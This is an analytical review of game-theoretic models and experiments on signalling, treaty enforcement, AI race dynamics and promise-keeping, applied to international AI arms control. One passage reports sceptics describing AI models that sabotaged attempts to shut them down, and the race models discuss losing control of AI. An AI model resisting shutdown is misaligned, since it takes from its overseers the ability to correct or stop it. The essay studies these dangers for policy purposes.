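Threats between rivals are even harder to believe than reassurances, because a government that would never fight has a reason to pretend that it would. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even private threats that carry no penalty in themselves can be informative if they might provoke the other side.

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Although sending the reply took no resources and staked no public reputation, it risked driving Russia into an alliance with France. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. Russia drew the right conclusion and from then on expected Germany to support Austria.

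A state that receives a threat may respond by building arms, draining the other side's resources or striking first. These dangers make a threat more credible, but they can keep a determined state quiet. It may hide its resolve so that it can catch its rival unprepared, and end up in a war that a frank warning would have prevented.

In Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), the receiving state has no such responses. If the two sides disagree about only one issue, the threatening state can't convey anything, because it would always claim to be willing to fight. With two issues it can, because it may be willing to give up one to get the other. In Trager's example, each issue has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a war to the threatening state. If that state says it would fight over the first issue but not the second, the other side becomes certain that it would fight over the first.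 If it says it would fight over either, the other side's estimate that only a double concession will prevent war rises from 36 to 69 per cent. It rises no further because states that would fight over neither issue make the same claim.

Most AI diplomacy involves no threat of war, so these numbers don't apply to it, but the point about priorities might. A government that demanded limits on AI in nuclear command and openly gave up its demand for limits on surveillance would reveal more about its priorities than one that endorsed every proposed red line.

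### Paying to be believed

Baliga and Sjöström regard an arms control treaty that no authority can enforce as pure cheap talk. On that view, making a promise legally binding adds nothing to it. The main reply is that governments can make their promises hard to fake.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can signal interests credibly. A leader who sinks costs spends money immediately, for example by mobilising troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, but the leader's willingness to spend it is informative. A leader who ties hands incurs no cost now but creates a penalty for failing to follow through later. The penalty is usually audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public promise. Fearon's earlier paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models an international crisis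 as a contest in which these costs rise the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who cared little about the dispute would back down early, so each side learns how much the other cares by seeing whether it persists.

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing seems plausible but does not always work in practice. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, adds that states often avoid tying their hands to stay flexible.

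Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) extends Fearon's two types of signal to four, which differ in when the sender bears a loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | CSET's examples for AI |
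|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification, tools to account for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investing in AI models that are easier to interpret |

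A costly signal is informative only if a careless government would not find it worth sending. Suppose a careful government gains 10 from winning a rival's trust and a careless one gains 6. Only the careful government would make a gesture that costs 8, so the gesture is convincing. But if the careless government gains 15, because it plans to exploit the trust, it will match any gesture the careful one is willing to make. Patell and Guest argue that a country faces this problem if it expects AI to give it a decisive advantage. An aggressive government would accept any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained one would, wait until it was strong enough, and then break its promise.

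Tied hands avoid this problem because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word, but the penalty has to exceed what the government would gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs are large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries could do little to punish a state that had become much stronger than all of them. A government's intentions can also change after it makes a promise, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones.

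They consider reducible costs more promising. For example, a country could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it showed restraint. There is little precedent for this, and the assets might have to be enormous. Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether anyone would abuse it, because a promise then only has to lower the rival's fear enough that it no longer wants to act first.

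A binding agreement can combine several of these costs. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) treats commitment and costly signalling as two of the main ways institutions might influence states. A government that spends months getting a treaty through a reluctant parliament has already used political capital on it. If the treaty gives courts, voters or other states a clear rule to point to, breaking it may also do the government more damage than breaking a declaration. But if a government ratifies a treaty easily and expects no one to complain about a breach, ratification is weak evidence of its concern.

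### What it would cost to break promises about AI

CSET includes unilateral policy statements and votes in international bodies among its examples of tied hands. They fit that description only if somebody can recognise a breach and penalise the sender for it. Few of the best-known statements about AI meet this standard.

| Statement or act | Cost of breaking or keeping it |
|---|---|
| One-sentence statement on extinction, 2023 | None. It promises no conduct, so signatories cannot break it. |
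| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Very little. Its promises of cooperation are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. |
| Leaders' call for human control of AI, September 2026 | Probably some embarrassment for a leader who went on to oppose mandatory testing. |
| Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the access employees have, September 2026 | Some loss of reputation if it broke the promise, since evaluators could complain publicly. |
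| OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models, 2026 | Lost time against competitors for as long as the pause lasted. |
| Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Lost sales for as long as it withheld the model. |

Even an expensive act can be hard to interpret. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its most capable model so far but decided that its hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* (2026). It gave access to selected technology partners instead. Giving up sales to the general public is better evidence of concern than signing a letter, but Anthropic kept some customers and gained publicity, so the net cost is unclear. The cost also falls if competitors restrict access too, and CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) reports that by late April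 leading companies were increasingly doing so with their most capable models.

Governments can change how much a company must give up to signal its concern about AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an American executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. The government had reportedly cut the period from 90 days after lobbying. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that takes part accepts a delay of up to a month that a less careful rival can avoid, so taking part is some evidence of sincere concern. A compulsory scheme might be safer, but it would reveal less about which companies were sincere because all of them would have to take part.

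Three days later, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. A company that keeps such limits must now give up government business. That loss makes keeping the limits a more credible signal of concern, but it also gives companies a strong reason to drop them.

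## Models of enforcement: why sincere concern may still not bind

Governments may fail to bind themselves even if they all sincerely fear advanced AI and know that the others do too. This is because a government that wants everyone to hold back may prefer that the others hold back while it carries on. No police force enforces agreements between governments, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do.

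### Catching a cheat in time

Talk alone can't produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma that two countries play only once. If they play repeatedly, a country that cheats may lose the other's restraint in later rounds.

Call a country's payoff in each round T if it races while the other holds back, R if both hold back and P if both race. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be its patience. At 0.9, it values a payoff in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Suppose both countries hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, and that they then race forever. If discovery takes k rounds, the choice looks like this:

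- A country that keeps its word gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total.
- A country that cheats gets T for k rounds and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The agreement then requires patience of at least 0.5 if the victim detects cheating after one round, about 0.71 after two rounds, 0.87 after five and 0.93 after ten. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives the same condition for continuous time. His delay includes the time the victim needs both to notice cheating and to respond, so a year spent deciding how to act on an inspector's report helps the cheater as much as a year of concealment.

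Patience here reflects a government's circumstances as well as its temperament. A government has less reason to care about later rounds if it may lose office soon or expects new technology to make the deal obsolete.

The formula assumes that punishment leaves a cheat worse off. If a head start let the cheat keep earning 2.5 per round after the other side resumed racing, the patience needed with a one-round delay would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If it earned 3 or more, no amount of patience would be enough. Fearon argues more generally that the threat of retaliation can fail when present gains change the future balance of power. If a short lead in AI can become permanent, this is the main reason AI arms control might be harder than the standard model implies.

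### Holding out for better terms

States have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and Fearon argues that the patience that helps with enforcement can make agreement harder. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and they hold out until one gives in. They start to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma only after that. The longer they expect the deal to last, the longer they may hold out, because better terms are worth more and a short delay in cooperation matters less.

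In one of his examples, a state gains 6 from the deal it prefers and 5 from the other, compared with having no deal. If both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they take a year on average to agree, and the chance that they agree within a year is 63 per cent. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and an 18 per cent chance of agreement within a year.

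These figures come from the equilibrium with the longest delays, and the model has others in which the states settle sooner. Real negotiators can also compromise, and it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience still causes delay when they can. Fearon therefore claims only that sensible states will sometimes get stuck in costly standoffs when both would gain from a deal.

Fearon finds this attitude in a memo that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in June 1955. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He thought the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. In the trade talks that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American delegation's authority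 from Congress was about to expire. These cases fit the theory, but Fearon could not measure governments' patience well enough to test it.

Governments negotiating over AI would have good reason to hold out for favorable terms. A freeze at today's capabilities would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling would let China catch up. Both governments might prefer either arrangement to an uncontrolled race and still spend years arguing about which to adopt. Fearon's model suggests that they would agree faster on a short-term deal, since less would depend on the terms.

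In this model, states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it. Fearon predicts that they will instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague commitments for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The AI summit declarations look like the second of these, though governments that didn't care much would produce similar texts.

### Why most states stay out

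When many states are involved, getting them to join a treaty may be harder than getting them to comply with it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, separates the two problems by assuming that states keep every treaty they join and asking how many would join.

Take ten identical states. Restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten held back, each would gain 6.5. No state would do so alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. Members of a treaty choose their policy jointly, so they hold back only if that makes them better off as a group, which takes at least four of them. Four is also where membership stops:

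- With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, and each of the six outsiders gets 4.
- If a member left, the remaining three would lose 0.5 each by holding back, so they would stop. The state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays.
- If a fifth state joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. It gets 4 by staying out.

The ten states together gain 26, compared with 65 if everyone joined.

The ten states could try to do better by agreeing that if any of them leaves, they all go back to racing. That threat would keep all ten in if they believed it. But once one state had left, the other nine would each get 5.5 by continuing to hold back and nothing by carrying out the threat, so they would meet again and agree not to enforce it.

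In Barrett's model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it gives each state. Keeping the benefit at 1 and changing the cost shows what follows from this:

| Cost of restraint | States that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each state if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
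| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All states join an agreement only when cooperation is worth very little, because when it is worth a lot, a few states will go ahead without the rest, and the rest, knowing this, can stay out.

This bleak result may not apply to every danger from AI. Barrett finds that two states can always sustain full cooperation, so if only the United States and China can build the most dangerous systems, participation is a smaller obstacle than it is for climate change. The obstacle grows as the technology spreads. Autonomous weapons, which many countries can build, are closer to the ten-state case. The model also assumes that each state's restraint helps everyone by the same amount. If any one country's uncontrolled AI could ruin the whole world, restraint by four states out of ten might achieve almost nothing, and each state's decision would depend much more on whether the last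 holdout could be persuaded.

### Wide treaties and deep ones

Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) calls this a choice between a "narrow but deep" and a "broad but shallow" treaty. In the example above, four states that hold back completely reduce the danger by as much as ten states that each hold back by 40 per cent.

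If every step costs the same, the total cost is also the same, at 14. But the first steps often cost the least. If the cost rises with the square of the effort, the total for the ten states is only 5.6. A modest treaty also needs only modest punishments, which its members are more willing to carry out. These are good reasons to prefer the wide treaty, although Barrett warns that full membership can disguise free-riding, since every state has joined but is doing too little.

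How much a shallow treaty on AI would help depends on the danger. Partial restraint may be useful against harms that grow gradually, such as the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. But if the harm begins when someone builds a system above a certain level of capability, a treaty that permits such systems won't prevent that harm, even if every country ratifies it.

Trade penalties can make a treaty both wide and deep. In the ten-state example, a state always saves 2.5 by staying out of a treaty that the others will keep, so a penalty above 2.5 would bring everyone in. Suppose each member refuses some trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.5 per member and costs the members nothing. With four members the penalty is only 2 and nobody else joins, but with six it is 3 and everyone else wants to join. The problem is then to get the first six states to join together, and a treaty can do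 this by entering into force only when six have ratified.

Refusing to trade with outsiders also hurts members, so outsiders may doubt that members will do it. The threat was credible in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, mainly because members worried that production of the banned chemicals would move to countries outside the treaty. Another option is to reward members. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's suggestion that countries in a climate agreement give one another trade benefits that outsiders can't get. An AI agreement could similarly offer members access to advanced chips, for as long as members controlled the supply.

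Barrett concludes that side payments alone have "virtually no effect" on what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve. The four members could pay a fifth state the 2.5 it would lose by joining. Its restraint would bring them 4 in total, so each would end up with 0.875 instead of 0.5. But any of the four could then get 4 by leaving while the others carried on. Payments are more useful when countries differ, because rich countries that already want an agreement can pay poorer ones to take part. It is then difficult to make sure that the rich countries pay.

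### Races in which everyone can lose

Models of AI races add a danger that the racers share. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) says this model showed how competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe each state loses C, which can be much more than 1.

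A simplified version shows why C matters so much. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15C, so it gains by cheating unless C is above about 2.3. If the winner shared some of the benefits so that the loser got 0.3, a C of about 1.3 would be enough to deter cheating.

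In this version, however, a state that expects its rival to race has no reason to pause, no matter how much it fears catastrophe. Pausing would leave the 15 per cent risk unchanged and give up any chance of winning. Above the threshold, the states are in a stag hunt, where each wants to pause only if the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

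The full model also allows for unequal capabilities and for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It has four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it occurs | What the states do |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | They fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level | Both race |
| Trust | Each would rather both paused, but fears that the other will race | Both pause or both race |
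| Subversion | One state has a lead and fears catastrophe, while the other sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both think a catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it | Both pause |

The case for a stable ban depends on C being high, and two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly believe C is high, but these are weak evidence of what the leaders who would make the decision believe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that a state cares only about its capabilities relative to its rival's. Because this assumption leaves the shared danger out of what states want, any state that slows down for safety loses, and everyone races.

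*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race between two firms over time. Each firm can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a sprint. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a sprinting firm. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

The firms' behavior depends on the size of that risk. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so all-out racing is no longer stable. Between these two thresholds, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable.

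With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.4 if both slowed down and about 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a slight lead that slowed down while its rival was committed to racing would get 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. Both firms can therefore want the safe outcome and still be right not to slow down first.

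Firms can also hide progress by keeping new models internal. In the middle range of risk, pacing then survives only if each firm learns of the other's progress soon enough. With the same numbers and a constant risk of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's equation gives a maximum detection delay of about 0.61 units of time. If the risk is 0.6, the maximum falls to 0.09, so firms must detect cheating faster when the race is less dangerous.

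This seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's developers make a single decision about safety, so a developer that learns it is slightly behind can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, which gives each a reason not to cheat. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. For a treaty, the useful information is whether the other side is keeping to the agreed limits, not exactly how far it has got.

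The effect of a lead is less clear. In Roussel and colleagues' model, near-equality is the most dangerous position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research will sometimes pause to let its rival catch up, and then they pace together. If it is too far ahead, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety research would mean giving up growth while still being exposed to the risk.

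Roussel and colleagues limit the race to two players, as do Fudenberg and Koh. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does too, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Barrett's results suggest that adding them could change the conclusions a good deal.

### Do treaties handicap the honest?

Some sceptics think a binding agreement on AI would be worse than none. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty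 of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

They consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and expertise.

They claim that the delay in the detection formula differs between the two sides. Suppose whistleblowers, journalists and courts would expose American cheating in one round, but Chinese cheating took ten rounds to discover. With the payoffs used earlier, the United States would comply if its patience were at least 0.5, while China would need at least 0.93. An agreement could then fail even if both governments were equally patient.

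That is a strong argument against a treaty that nobody can check, but a weaker one against a treaty that parties can check and leave. Suppose a country gets 0 per round when it holds back and its rival cheats, has patience of 0.9, and discovers cheating after five rounds and then races too. Signing is better than racing from the start if the chance that the rival is honest exceeds about 17 per cent, because the loss is small and temporary while the gains from cooperation could last. But if cheating let the rival win outright and left the honest country with −9 in every round, that chance would have to exceed 83 per cent. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a country that falls behind in AI can recover.

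The historical examples support a slightly different argument from the sceptics'. Dodge and Hochberg say that the other parties knew about Germany's violations but lacked the political will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem. Anyone proposing an AI treaty has to explain what the other parties would do after discovering a breach, and why they would be willing to.

Another reply is that many objections are to one country stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A treaty that bound both the United States and China would not give China that advantage if both complied. If a catastrophe would hurt a country that cheated as much as the country it cheated, China would have its own reasons to comply, although a country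 that was behind and took the danger less seriously might still gamble on overtaking.

Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that danger. They describe AI models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and call it "incredibly important" to find some way to control the spread of the most advanced systems. Their policy of denying technology to rivals might slow that spread, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of its own AI.

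## Laboratory and survey experiments on promises

Predictions about promises are hard to test on governments because nobody can rerun a treaty negotiation with one condition changed. Researchers instead test them on individuals, often students playing games for small sums of money. They can change one feature of a game, such as how much the players know about a shared danger, and see whether the players still keep their promises.

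### Pledging to avert a catastrophe

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game about avoiding a shared loss. The instructions did not mention the climate, so the results could apply to other dangers with a tipping point. Players were in groups of ten, and the game had four steps:

1. Each player receives ten cheap chips, worth 10 cents each if kept, and ten expensive ones, worth €1 each. Each also has €20 that they cannot contribute but can lose.
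2. Everyone proposes a target for the group and pledges a personal contribution. The whole group sees these figures, which bind nobody.
3. All the players decide at the same time, anonymously and only once, how many chips to contribute.
4. Every chip contributed pays each member of the group 5 cents. If the total is below a threshold, each member loses a larger sum.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15 each. In the other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. Players knew these ranges, but a computerised wheel chose the actual values only after they had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

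| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but contributed about half as much. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one person in each gave far less than promised. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged.

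Keeping a promise is in each player's interest as long as the others keep theirs, as in a stag hunt. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each. If the tenth player held back one expensive chip, they would save €1 but lose €15, because the group would be one chip short. Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is much more than the €1 saved.

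If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a single chip is unlikely to be decisive. Each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. With the 5-cent return, the player gets 20 cents for giving up €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be €14 better off if everyone gave everything than if nobody gave anything.

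Players used their announcements to coordinate when they knew the threshold, and to get others to contribute when they didn't. With an unknown threshold, the best target for the group was 200, but many players proposed less because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Players can still cooperate when the threshold is slightly uncertain. Let X be the loss, w the width in chips of the range of possible thresholds, c the cost of an expensive chip, and b the amount its contributor gets back. Contributing is worthwhile when X/w + b is at least c, so the range can be no wider than X/(c − b). In this game, that limit is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips.

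Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. In the table, the results for a known threshold and for the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its contributor | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
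|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the 145–155 range, the other six groups had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, but every group suffered it when the range was 140–160. Promise-keeping declined more gradually, and about half the players still kept their pledges in games that usually ended in catastrophe. A fairly honest group can fail if its members pledge too little or if a minority cheats.

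These players had only one chance to contribute, whereas governments can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds in which to contribute, with new pledges halfway through. Ninety per cent of groups reached a known threshold of $120. When the threshold was a random amount between $0 and $240, only 30 per cent of groups contributed at least $120. Average contributions fell much less, from $119 to $101.

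Some groups began with the wide range and received an unexpected warning after five rounds. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 had little effect. When the warning narrowed it to $108–132, contributions rose and 70 per cent of groups reached $120. There were only ten groups in each version, so the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance, but the rise in contributions in the second half was statistically significant.

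In a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and varied how much of their money groups needed to contribute to reach a threshold. When the threshold was known, all groups succeeded if they needed half of their money, but only 64 per cent did if they needed three-quarters. Uncertainty about the threshold had no significant effect on contributions in the easier game, but in the harder one it cut the share of groups reaching the midpoint of the possible range from 64 to 28 per cent. Knowing where the threshold is may therefore not be enough if avoiding the danger is expensive.

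### Is AI like the uncertain case?

The danger of losing control of AI looks more like one with an unknown threshold than one with a known threshold. Nobody can say how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it, and the answer may depend on its design and on progress in safety research. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, whereas researchers don't agree on the odds for AI. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty also harms cooperation when players don't know the odds.

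This is one explanation for why governments can sign alarming declarations and then do little. Each may want everyone to stop before the threshold but believe that its own next model probably won't cross it.

But the formula also suggests that a worse catastrophe should make cooperation easier. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the range could have been about 158 chips wide before the incentive to cooperate disappeared, so even the players facing a range of 100–200 should have cooperated. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test such a large loss. Governments that regarded human extinction as a serious possibility would have a strong reason to hold back despite great uncertainty.

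Doubt that any threshold is within reach makes cooperation harder. Someone who saw only a 5 per cent chance of one would treat the €150 loss as an expected loss of €7.50, and the widest range of uncertainty about the threshold compatible with cooperation would fall to about 8 chips. A government that expects a lasting advantage from racing also has a higher cost of restraint, c, which narrows the range further. Safety tests could help by showing more precisely where the danger begins, but cooperation in the experiments required very precise information, and Barrett and Dannenberg warn that signs of an approaching tipping point tend to arrive late.

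A red line that diplomats choose is not a threshold in this sense. If they agreed to ban models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, slightly exceeding the limit would not automatically cause a disaster, so governments would need to penalize violations themselves. Autonomous weapons may have no natural threshold, in which case fear of a tipping point would do little to restrain governments.

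### Talk and punishment

The results of many other experiments are more favourable to promises. Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, found that people cooperate more when they can communicate. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages.

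Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, tested Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). Players drew on a common resource that becomes less productive when overused. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, some could only fine one another, and some talked once and could then impose fines.

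Letting players talk was surprisingly effective. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, summarises the research as showing that players who can communicate reach agreements, keep them and come much closer to the best use of the resource. Fines without discussion helped less, partly because players paid to impose them. Agreements backed by fines that the players had chosen themselves worked very well. Later researchers have disagreed about whether fines add anything once people can talk. Mestelman et al. (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, conclude from the original work that a group may not need an outside regulator.

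These findings are compatible with the failures in Magdeburg. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could exchange only two numbers through a computer, and couldn't discuss a plan, ask questions or challenge anyone. Every group could make pledges, so the experiment shows how uncertainty affects people who can already communicate, not whether communication helps. Players who didn't know the threshold still contributed far more than the zero that theory predicted, although many gave only their cheap chips. Communication may have helped, but these groups still didn't contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe.

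Face-to-face talk also works partly by helping people decide whom to trust. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that it raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and attributed roughly 74 per cent of the increase to players working out how cooperative their partner was. This is a problem for diplomacy because a negotiator may correctly judge that their counterpart is trustworthy but learn little about the government that person represents.

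*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some kinds of statement did not increase cooperation, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to their actions. Firmer promises therefore do not always increase cooperation, although a commitment by one player differs from a treaty that binds several at once.

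Governments often review one another's pledges, which is a step between talk and punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied this in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of five faced an uncertain threshold and contributed in two stages. Players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the grades had no effect on earnings.

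Reviews raised targets and pledges more reliably than they raised contributions. Contributions were highest when players knew that the others would grade them at the end. They were 19 per cent higher than without review, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent, but the difference in contributions was not statistically significant at the usual level. Players rewarded big promises when they graded pledges before anyone had contributed, but when they graded at the end, they marked people down for promising a lot and giving little. A review of AI pledges would probably need evidence of what governments or companies had done, since reviewing their plans could just encourage more impressive plans.

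### Do voters punish broken promises?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz tested whether leaders face audience costs. He asked American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

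That is a substantial penalty, but the president in Tomz's experiment had promised to fight, whereas an AI agreement would require a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues compared the two kinds of promise in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). Respondents punished a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but less severely than one who backed down from a threat. If the same is true of AI, a leader would lose less support by resuming a race than by failing to carry out a threat.

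Voters' reactions to a broken promise also depend on their views of the policy. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Chaudoin told Americans about a leader who might break a trade agreement. People who already had strong views on trade reacted little to the breach, while others reacted more. An AI treaty might therefore have the least influence on people who care most about winning the AI race or stopping it.

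Snyder and Borghard argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders seldom put themselves in the position Tomz described, preferring ambiguous statements that leave them room to retreat. They also argue that voters often care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. An experimenter can tell respondents that a president made a specific promise and broke it, but few governments have promised anything that specific about AI.

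Leaders can also say that circumstances have changed. Levendusky and Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president who cited new information to justify backing down lost less support. AI changes so quickly that a leader will nearly always have new information to cite. A precise agreement makes this excuse harder to use, particularly if it specifies which developments would justify an exception.

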